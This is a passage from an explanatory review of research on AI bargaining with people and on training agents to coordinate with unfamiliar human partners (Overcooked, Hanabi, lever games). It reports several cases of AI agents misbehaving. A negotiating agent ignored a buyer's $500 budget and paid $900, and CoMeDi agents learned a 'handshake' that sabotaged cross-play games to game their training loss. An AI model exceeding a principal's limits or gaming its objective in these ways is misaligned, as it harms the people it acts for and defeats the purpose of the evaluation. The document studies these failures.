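GPT-5.4 differed from a human opponent both in how it bargained and in what participants knew about it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of being labelled an AI by having people make every decision. They placed 2,234 participants in groups of three and labelled each player "Human" or "AI". Opponents saw this label, but the player did not.

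In each of ten rounds, a group of three players had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. In groups that included both players presented as AI and players presented as human, those presented as AI earned £0.73 a round and those presented as human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%.

The AI label made players slightly less likely to be part of a deal (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from their smaller shares in the deals they joined. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first proposed giving the human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4.

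Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.148 a round in those groups and £0.160 where the AI was described as independent, a difference too small to be reliable. This fits the Osaka result, where people were more willing to accept low offers when a person stood to benefit, but did not make better offers themselves. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may therefore get worse terms than they would in person, even if the agent bargains exactly as they would.

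### Bargaining through an agent

When an LLM agent bargains on someone's behalf, the results also depend on its model and instructions. Liang and Xu tested these choices in 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the seller didn't. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each round of delay reduced the value of the deal.

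The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's policy is a best response given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs consistently as offers arrive. For example, a seller might infer from a buyer's refusal that demand is probably low. Deals in the benchmark take an average of 1.25 rounds.

The LLM agents averaged 2.98 rounds per negotiation. They reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before counting delay, but delay reduced the gain by 21% to 34% of the possible total. The size of that loss depends on how much each round is assumed to reduce the gain. Because software can exchange offers in seconds, Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

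| Choice | Measured difference |
|---|---|
| Weakest or strongest models | Captured 91.0% or 98.9% of the possible gain before delay |
| Weakest, middle or strongest models | One side accepted a loss in 19.2%, 0.6% or 0% of negotiations |
| OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, with copies of one model on both sides | Buyer received 40%, 50% or 70% of the gain |
| GPT-5-mini with conversation or with numerical offers only | Buyer received 41.9% or 51.3% of the gain |

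More capable models created more value and made fewer loss-making deals, contrary to Shah and colleagues' conclusion. Capability had less effect on how the buyer and seller split the gain. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer received 37.9% of the gain and a GPT-5-mini buyer received 35.2%.

The provider made a larger difference, and which provider did best depended on the role. Against other companies' strongest models, Google's received 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's model, though highly capable, received only 27% as a seller.

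Each side's patience, as described in the prompts, had the strongest influence on the split and accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, if each round of delay reduces the value of the gain by 10% for both sides, the first to propose gets about 53% of it. If the reduction is only 5% for the first proposer and still 10% for the other side, the first proposer's share rises to 69%.

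A company can't easily change how much it loses from delay, but it can instruct its agent to bargain as if it lost less. In Liang and Xu's experiment, both agents knew each side's stated patience. A real supplier would have to decide whether to believe such a claim, just as it would if a company announced that it was committed to one contract. If both companies exaggerated their patience, their agents could also take longer to reach a deal, increasing both companies' actual losses from delay.

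The people who write the instructions add further variation. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which results varied more when people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them than when people did the negotiating themselves. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. Warmer agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

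Delegation can also produce a deal that the person would have refused. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. The agent had negotiated a discount from $1,000 but ignored the budget. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models automatically check every contract for a loss before signing. A similar check could enforce a spending limit.

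### Which differences could prevent a deal?

The clearest danger is that a proposer misjudges which offers a person will refuse. A Bayesian agent that expects people to accept any gain would make this mistake, and some language models may too. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of the ten models tested offered more when the other side could refuse than when it had to accept.

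A model that doesn't account for refusal can still avoid it by making generous offers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, found that LLM proposers gave up a large share of the total payoff, and even more when the responder was human.

Different expectations about price could also prevent a deal. In the house sale, a model buyer whose offers stay near $225,000 might meet a human seller who expects about $230,000. Each could mistake the other's position for a final limit and walk away, even though any price between $225,000 and $235,000 would suit both. Shah and colleagues did not test such mixed pairs.

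Researchers have found that a mismatch in model family made deals less likely, but they have measured this only between AI agents. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) had older GPT and Gemini models bargain over consumer goods. All but one of the models generally reached deals more often with models from their own family than with those from the other. GPT-4o, for example, did so in four of five simulated markets. The cause is unknown. Liang and Xu's newer agents almost always reached a deal, though their task was different.

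For people facing an AI system, the best available measurement suggests the opposite, because failures in Osaka were rarer with GPT-5.4 than between two people. But a mis-prediction can go unnoticed when one party concedes easily. When GPT-5.4 refused an offer and then proposed something worse for itself, the game usually still ended in a deal, but GPT-5.4 got fewer points. A count of failed deals would miss that loss. If an AI agent were bargaining on someone's behalf, that person would bear the loss.

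## Can an AI system learn to work with people without data about people?

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 on a vast amount of human writing before people in Osaka bargained with it. The small neural networks that play Overcooked and Hanabi usually start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error which actions raise the score. Researchers have looked for ways to prepare these networks for human partners without data from human games. The simplest method is self-play, but in the parcel game, agents from separate runs could settle on different doors.

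### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise both get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1 and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself quickly learns to pull one of the nine better levers. A slight accidental preference for the fourth lever is enough to make the agent settle on it, because the copy shares that preference and every match strengthens it. Another training run may settle on the seventh, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine.

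| Rule | Score with a copy | Score with a stranger who uses the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever that pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A well-trained self-play agent may settle on any of the nine levers that pay 1, but never on the one that pays 0.9. Yet the 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both identify from the payoffs alone, because the other nine pay the same. Choosing it gives up only 0.1 here, but it would still be the better choice if it paid 0.12. Strangers who each choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11.

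Self-play has a further problem in longer games, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Once two copies in a cooperative game have found a pattern that works, neither gains by trying anything else, whereas copies in a competitive game keep looking for each other's weaknesses and so keep meeting new situations. One of the paper's self-play agents learned to circle the Counter Circuit kitchen clockwise and rarely entered some parts of it. If a person comes round the other way, such an agent can end up in situations it has hardly practised.

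### Other-Play: training with a relabelled copy

Hu and colleagues based a training method, Other-Play, on the lever game. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of renaming the parts of a game that leave everything else unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 rearrangements of the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains.

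Let J(a, b) be the average score when policies a and b play together. Self-play searches for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play searches for the policy with the highest average J(π, φ(π)), where φ(π) is the same policy after a randomly chosen symmetry φ has renamed everything. In the lever game, suppose a policy pulls the odd lever with probability w and otherwise pulls one fixed lever among the other nine. After renaming, the copy's fixed lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the average score is 0.9w² + (1 − w)²/9. This is 0.11 when w is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when w is 1.

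At the start of every training game, the software randomly renames the colours separately for each player. In Hanabi, one agent may therefore receive a card as red while its partner receives the same card as blue. A private code in which "red" means "play your newest card" stops working, because the partner receives a different colour each game. Codes that don't depend on particular colours keep working, so training favours them.

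In Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when Hu and colleagues paired them with separately trained partners. They also scored higher with people, in results that the paper calls preliminary. But the method has gaps:

- Somebody has to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard.
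- Some arbitrary codes survive the renaming. A pair could agree that any hint about colour means "play" and any hint about number means "discard". The reverse would work equally well, and reshuffling the colours rules out neither.
- The method ignores labels by design, but people use them. Schelling's players matched on "heads" because of its name, and someone facing ten unmarked levers might simply pull the one on the left.

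*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses the first gap by learning the symmetries, including ones that go beyond renaming. With 11 learned symmetries, Hanabi agents averaged 23.6 out of 25 when paired with transformed copies of themselves. This score shows that they could handle those 11 transformations, but a stranger's habits may not resemble them.

Researchers have begun to test language models on the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a tiny card game with symmetrical payoffs, so the players have to choose the same code from several equally good ones.

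### Off-belief learning: taking the past literally

A year after Other-Play, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach to avoiding private codes. For example, two Hanabi players might agree to point out a green card only when it is playable, but a stranger who points one out may not mean that it is playable.

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret all its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, π₀. In the basic version, π₀ acts at random. A random player would mention green just as often whether or not the card was useful, so the hint means only that the card is green. At the start of a game, only 1s are playable, and 3 of the 10 green cards are 1s. Ignoring the cards you can see, your green card therefore has a 30% chance of being playable, while the convention would make it certain.

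The agent expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, so it learns to give hints, because it can count on the partner to use their literal content. In the level-k reasoning of the narrow-gap example, by contrast, a level-1 player treats its partner as random in both the past and the future. It has no reason to give a hint, since a random partner would ignore it.

To train such an agent, the software takes the history a player has seen and draws new hidden cards consistent with it, assuming that all earlier moves were random. It then estimates how well each possible action would turn out from there. Hu and colleagues prove that in turn-based games of limited length, this process has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's own choices. The last player's choice depends only on the payoffs and on beliefs already fixed by π₀, so it can be worked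 out first, then the choice before it, and so on back to the start. Two companies could therefore train compatible agents without communicating, provided both used this method with the same settings.

A level-1 agent, which relied on no conventions, scored 20.92 out of 25 with a copy of itself. Training again with the finished policy as the new π₀ produces a level-2 agent, which assumes that its partner gives hints for a reason. For example, if a level-1 partner mentions playable green cards twice as often as unplayable ones, a hint about your green card raises the chance that it is playable from 30% to 6/13, or about 46%. Later levels draw further inferences in the same way. In Hanabi, these higher levels did better than level 1 in cross-play and with a program that imitates people.

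The agents are still useful as reference points. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) uses five levels of them to study how conventions develop, because researchers know how much interpretation each level allows. Researchers can also build such a series of levels without off-belief learning. Cui and colleagues got competitive Hanabi results from ordinary level-k reasoning by training all the levels at the same time.

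A unique solution can still be a bad one. Suppose the players in the lever game move in turn, but the second can't see the first pull. If the second player treats the first pull as random, it values each of the nine levers at 0.1 and the odd one at 0.09, so it picks at random among the nine. The first player expects this and does the same. Every training run produces the same policy, but the players match only one time in nine.

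The method also helps little when no information is hidden. Cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing hidden to redraw. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this point about a related technique and uses varied partners instead.

### Practising with a crowd

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduces Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an agent with a varied population of AI partners. Researchers run self-play many times from different random starting points, which yields agents with different habits. They also save earlier versions of each agent, which are less skilled partners. Then they freeze the population and train a new agent to get the highest average score with its members. In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play, and people said they preferred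 it. It also scored higher with people than an agent that had trained with an imitation of human players.

Such a population would not help in the lever game. Among 20 self-play agents, at least three must pull the same lever. The new agent would learn to pull the most popular lever in its own population, which would be different in the next population. In a kitchen, an agent can watch which way the other cook turns and then step aside. Varied partners are useful mainly when the agent has time during a game to notice what kind of partner it has.

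Training from different random starting points may not produce very different partners. Two Overcooked pairs can divide the jobs identically and differ only in the routes they walk to the pots. A measure that compares their movements would count them as different, although a member of one pair could work with a member of the other without trouble.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore count two conventions as different when their members play badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. The loss for a new convention π, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

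−J(π, π) + α J(π, π*) − β M(π, π*)

where π* is whichever earlier convention works best with π. The first term rewards a high score in self-play. The second penalises a high score in cross-play with π*, and α sets how strongly.

Agents trained with these two terms alone learn to cheat. For example, a cook might start the game by putting a plate down in an odd place, where a copy of itself would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the cook treats its partner as coming from another convention and stops working, because training rewards a low score with such partners. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. The sabotage makes two conventions look different even when they do the job in the same way.

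The third term, with weight β, is meant to prevent this. M is the score in mixed play, where a game starts as a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves and switches to pure self-play at an unannounced moment. A player who sees an ignored plate can no longer conclude that a low score is wanted, because the rest of the game may count as self-play. The researchers tested this with two players who move along a line of five spots and score by landing on the same one. Without mixed play, players sabotaged 16% of cross-play games by stepping off the line. With β at 0.5, they sabotaged no games, and players using the new convention still scored perfectly with each other. With β at 1, the new convention copied the old one in 24% of games.

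The researchers then trained a single agent to play well with a copy of itself while also imitating each of the eight conventions in the situations that arise under that convention. Twenty-five people played with the agent in Coordination Ring.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |
| Agent trained on conventions that differ in their actions | 2.24 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 2.48 |
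| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |

CoMeDi clearly beat the other agents. Its lead over the human expert was only just statistically significant.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

All the Overcooked agents described so far trained in the same kitchen where they were tested. Jha and colleagues kept the partner the same and varied the kitchen instead. Their method, Cross-environment Cooperation, is ordinary self-play, except that each training game takes place in a newly generated setting.

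The first test was a small grid game in which two players start on opposite sides. They earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares and lose 1 point for every step that passes. On a fixed grid, a self-play pair learns something like "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when red meets a blue that also goes up. A Fictitious Co-Play agent can learn to go wherever its partner doesn't, but it fails when the green squares move.

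Players who reach their squares in three steps lose 3 points and then gain 2 points a step for the remaining 97, which gives them 191 out of a notional 200, or 0.955. An agent trained on random grids scored 0.931 with strangers on a grid left out of its training. This is probably because the squares were in different places each time, so memorising a route didn't help. The agent's policy had to depend on where the squares and its partner were, which made it less likely to develop private habits.

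Some room still remains, though. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares that worked equally well, the score with strangers on the fixed grid dropped to 0.404. Fictitious Co-Play scored even lower, 0.251, on the grid it had trained on.

The generator for Overcooked can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and the five standard ones were left out of training. This test is easier than one on entirely new layouts, because the generator takes its walls from those five kitchens and rearranges the pots, onions, plates and serving areas. Even so, Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in all 100 new ones.

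Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, despite never having trained in either kitchen. They scored lower than E3T, a 2023 method that trains an agent with a partially randomised copy of itself and has it predict the partner's next action. Yet people rated the varied-kitchen agents higher than E3T and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents yield to people even when the person's plan is poor, which lowers the score.

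### Varying both

Varying partners and kitchens together worked badly at first. When Jha and colleagues combined their generator with E3T's partly random partners, cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They thought the combination might need larger networks and longer training.

In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reported a version that works, called Cross-Environment Co-Play. Training has two stages:

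1. Several agents train separately by self-play across generated kitchens. The researchers save an early, a middle and a late version of each and freeze them.
2. A new agent trains with partners drawn from this population, also across generated kitchens.

In the second stage, the new agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has observed and the action it is about to take. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without some implicit model of its partner. Removing this task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

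In the human test, 73 people each played in one of the same two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Besides the new agent, these were Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, Cross-environment Cooperation, MEP (which rewards a population for behaving unpredictably) and PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner). The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, even though four of them had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

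The comparison left out E3T, which had scored higher with people than Cross-environment Cooperation did in the earlier experiment, so we don't know whether the new method would beat E3T.

The agent seems to adapt by tracking its partner's general skill, not what a particular partner is about to do. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal activity whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the upper pot's last onion to the partner. With an unskilled partner, it more often walks to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. This is the same choice as in Carroll and colleagues' two-move game,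 where the safer move is better if the partner is likely to make a mistake.

### Making partners take a detour

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to produce varied training partners without generating new kitchens. The method penalises partners for coming close to certain states of the game. For example, a partner that loses points for using the left-hand corridor has to deliver soup another way, and the alternative it learns is usually sensible. The main agent isn't told which states are penalised. It spends half its training with these partners and half with copies of itself, and its own score is the game's real score, without the penalties.

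Blocking the wrong state would make the partner useless. For example, a partner that can't go near the plates can't serve anything. The software therefore estimates how much each block lowers the partner's score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones.

The benefit is largest where there are many equally good conventions. In one test, four players on a small grid each had to reach a different goal, which they could do in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar partners. With unfamiliar partners, Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

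Kang and colleagues also compared older methods in Overcooked. The table shows average cross-play scores for pairs trained by the same method.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Cross-environment Cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
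| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play, now five years old, still performs well. It beats Cross-environment Cooperation in three of these four kitchens, but Jha and colleagues found the opposite on average, so the ranking of these methods depends on who runs the comparison. The two teams trained Fictitious Co-Play for very different lengths of time (30 million steps here, 3 billion in Jha and colleagues' study), and small differences in the software could also matter.

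State blocking has not solved the problem either. In Counter Circuit, its agents score 246 with copies of themselves and still score about a third less with strangers. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each environment, which tends to make results look better. In their human test, 40 people played with state-blocking agents and with agents from older methods. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. The test could not include Cross-Environment Co-Play, which did not exist yet, and the November paper on Cross-Environment Co-Play did not include state blocking, so the two strongest recent methods have never been tested with the same group of people.

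### Which kind of variety helps?

A more varied training population does not always produce a better partner for people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how much the members of each population differed in their choice of action in the same situation. CoMeDi's population scored 0.43, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and the new method's 0.30, but CoMeDi's did not produce the best partner. The score is an average, so it can also miss near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the population that MEP had trained to be unpredictable contained two agents that behaved almost identically.

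These figures come from complete methods that differ in several other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of variety. Kang and colleagues' tests in Counter Circuit isolate it better because they removed one component of state blocking at a time. The cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the detouring partners, to 69 without the ordinary partners, and to 119 when the software chose blocks at random instead of avoiding the damaging ones. An agent apparently needs practice both with ordinary partners and with partners that do the job competently but in unusual ways.

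This may also explain why E3T's random moves combined so badly with changing kitchens. A random move contains no information about what the partner will do next, so the agent can't learn much from watching it. But a partner that avoids the left-hand corridor does so throughout the game, and an agent that notices can plan around it. Saved early versions of an agent are also predictable in this way, because a clumsy partner generally stays clumsy. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by using random, clumsy and detouring partners in the same training method and trying the resulting agents with people.

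### Do artificial partners behave like people?

Sarkar and colleagues checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions their 25 participants had followed. Twenty mostly followed the first, the one plain self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent was the worst partner of all. Nobody followed any convention perfectly, and an agent that has learned only one can fail the first time its partner deviates from it. CoMeDi's extra conventions probably helped more by preparing the agent for deviations than by matching particular people.

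The count may also overstate how readily people adopt that convention on their own. It comes from games with the CoMeDi agent, and people adapt to their partners. If the agent tended to start with that convention, some participants may have gone along with it.

An AI agent that works well with unfamiliar AI partners may not work well with people. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, the agents trained in varied kitchens beat E3T in cross-play but scored lower than E3T with human partners.

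People who play badly seem to be the hardest to prepare for. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent predicted human movements better than chance, but its predictions were more accurate in games that went well. An early version of a self-play agent is a poor substitute for a human beginner. It may wander or get stuck because it hasn't learned what to do with the onions, while a beginner understands the task but struggles with the controls.

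Most of these tests also let the agent see everything its partner did. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in layouts where the partner often moves out of view. They used 12 unfamiliar artificial partners with built-in preferences. In the ring-shaped layout, Fictitious Co-Play scored 48, the method that learns symmetries scored 49, and an agent trained to estimate its hidden partner's position and next action scored 126. In another layout the same agent scored 25, barely ahead of the rest, so knowing roughly where a partner has gone is not always enough.

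Nearly all the artificial partners are also limited in that they play for the highest score. They may take a strange route or drop things on the way, but they still work toward the soup that earns the most. The agent that spoiled a person's tomato soup had trained only with partners like these. More training runs of the same kind would have produced more partners that make onion soup, because it earns the most.

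## What does data about people add?

Recordings of people playing can show habits and preferences that score-maximising partners lack, but they take time and money to collect, and they cover only the people who took part.

### A practice partner copied from people

Carroll and colleagues used such recordings in their original Overcooked experiments. They recorded pairs of online workers in each of the five standard kitchens and discarded games whose scores one person could roughly have reached alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

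The researchers split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and used behavioural cloning to train a separate model on each half. Each model was a small neural network that took in 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, and gave the probability that a person would take each of the six actions. One model served as a practice partner and the other as the human proxy for testing, so the agents were tested with a partner they hadn't practised with. Both models sometimes kept repeating a useless action, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

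They then froze the practice partner and trained an agent by trial and error to score as much as possible with it. The trained agent is approximately a best response to the cloned human. In four kitchens, the agent started with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do the work.

Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of three, did much worse with the proxy than with themselves, and struggled to match the score of a clone paired with the proxy. The best-response agent did better than all of these, but not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself, because it had practised with an imperfect copy.

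Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of trained agent. The best-response agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant, and in some cases it did better with a person than two people did together. However, these results exclude 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent or deliberately getting in its way. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance.

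The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until they gave way. In Cramped Room, it always delivered soup by the same route. People learned to stay clear, but the proxy could not learn to do so. People had to adapt less to the best-response agent, since it could follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

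In Overcooked, a rough imitation of human play is a better practice partner than a copy of the agent, but these results don't establish that the partner has to resemble a person. The imitation also behaves more erratically and so exposes the agent to more situations, which could explain its advantage. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their population-trained agent should have benefited from variety too, but that population had only three agents. Fictitious Co-Play later used a larger, varied population of artificial partners and scored higher with people than an agent trained with imitated human play.

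### How a wrong model trapped the planner

Carroll and colleagues also tested planning programs, which choose moves by looking ahead, in two of the kitchens. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did well, but one that modeled its partner with the other clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

For example, suppose the planner and its partner meet in a narrow passage. The planner's model predicts that the partner will step aside, so the planner waits, but the partner waits too. Since nothing in the kitchen has changed, the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers made every agent in these tests always take its most likely action, so no random move could break the loop.

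The best-response agent coped much better than the planner, although it had learned from a clone with similar faults. The clone's choices varied during training, so the agent had practised many versions of the same encounter. The planner relied on a single prediction at each step and didn't revise its model when the prediction failed. An imperfect partner model can therefore be good enough for training an agent but too inaccurate for planning, unless the planner allows for errors in the model.

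### Choosing a convention from a few observations

Recordings can also be useful when there are far too few to clone a person. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) considered an agent that is about to join a group with an established convention. For example, self-play can teach the agent how to drive but not which side of the road the group uses, which it can learn from a few observations of the group.

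Their method adds observations of a group's behavior to self-play. Each observation pairs a situation with the action a group member took in it. Training rewards the agents for scoring well in the game and for giving the observed actions a high probability, which makes learning more likely to end at the group's convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the observations as enlarging that convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play leads to it.

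Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Across 20 ordinary self-play runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. With the new method, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer to learn the right side for its group. Behavioural cloning from the same 20 observations produced a poor driver.
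- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol (20 × 19 × 18). Cloning was enough for the speaker, which had only three symbols to learn, but not for the listener, which also had to find its way. The new method worked for both.
- **Stag Hunt.** Two players could each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting earns nothing until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, agents often learned it.

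In the Stag Hunt, the observations led to a better convention than agents found without them. But the weight on the observations can create a false convention. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that chooses the same. All five should end up choosing the same option. If training forces one agent to choose A, the other four may settle on B and leave it earning nothing. Reducing the weight to zero during training avoids this, although a fixed weight caused no obvious problems in the three games.

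The method also assumes that the group is at an equilibrium. This was reasonable in these tests because all the groups were artificial agents that had finished learning. People often make mistakes or are still learning, which is why Carroll and colleagues rejected the assumption for Overcooked. In their two-move game, an agent that assumes equilibrium play would go left no matter how often the person made mistakes. More observations of that person wouldn't help as long as the agent was still trained to find an equilibrium.

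Pooling observations from different groups causes a related problem. If half the recorded drivers come from a town that keeps left and half from one that keeps right, the data don't favour either convention, so the agent needs to know which town's drivers it is about to meet.

### Staying close to human play

With enough recordings, cloning can reproduce most ordinary moves, but it tends to miss the planning behind strong ones. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs that each learned from about 10 million human games at one skill level. The strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly worse than they do, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Programs that search many moves ahead without human data play superbly, but people find many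 of their moves hard to understand.

Human-regularised search combines the two. The program estimates the value of each action by looking ahead, then subtracts a penalty for departing from human play. The size of the penalty depends on a number called lambda (λ). For a single decision, the policy with the best balance gives each action a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ)

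where exp is the exponential function. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but the search values A at 1 and B at 2. With λ at 1, the two products are 0.9 × e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives 77% for A and 23% for B.

| λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 1.23 |
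| 0.46 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 94% | 1.94 |

A large λ reproduces human play and a small one follows the search. An action that people never take has a probability of 0 at any λ above zero, however high a value the search assigns it.

Jacob and colleagues found that adding a little search to a clone of human play made it better at predicting human moves. In chess, the strongest Maia model predicted 53.2% of human moves by itself and 54.3% with a well-chosen amount of search. When search had too much influence, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some settings predicted people better than the clone did and also beat the clone in more than 90% of games. This makes sense if strong players also look ahead, which a pure clone does not do.

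Jacob and colleagues also applied the idea to a version of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, without messages between players. The players move at the same time, so the program must search for an equilibrium in which every player is penalized for departing from human play. The program predicted human moves about as well as a clone did and played much better than the clone against earlier programs. For chess and Go, the researchers measured strength only against the clones, so those results don't show how well people could work with such an agent.

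### From human-like play to a Hanabi partner

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested the idea in a cooperative game with real people. They started from about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games on the website BoardGameArena, roughly 130 times as many as Dizdarević and colleagues later released for their Hanabi challenge. A clone trained on these games averaged 19.72 out of 25 with a copy of itself. The method builds on that clone:

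1. **Make better practice partners.** Human-regularised search plays 250,000 new games at several values of λ, and a new model learns from them. The model can imitate a range of skill levels, averaging from 21.8 to 22.7 with a copy of itself.
2. **Train a best response to these partners.** The agent pays a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. At the setting used, it chooses a move that is ten times less common among people only if the move seems worth at least 0.23 points more.
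3. **Search again during play.** The agent stays close to what it learned in step 2 unless looking ahead reveals a much better move. This is meant to catch serious blunders in unfamiliar situations.

The penalty in step 2 addresses a weakness of ordinary best responses. An agent may discover that an odd hint happens to make the clone play the correct card. The hint raises the score in training, but a person who receives it may not understand it. Hu and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when a plain best response to the original clone averaged 23.19 with that clone, a suspiciously high score for such a weak partner.

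The researchers recruited 56 testers from social media and Hanabi forums. Each tester played one game with the plain best response, one with the new agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and usernames hid the partners' identities. The testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the new agent |
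|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

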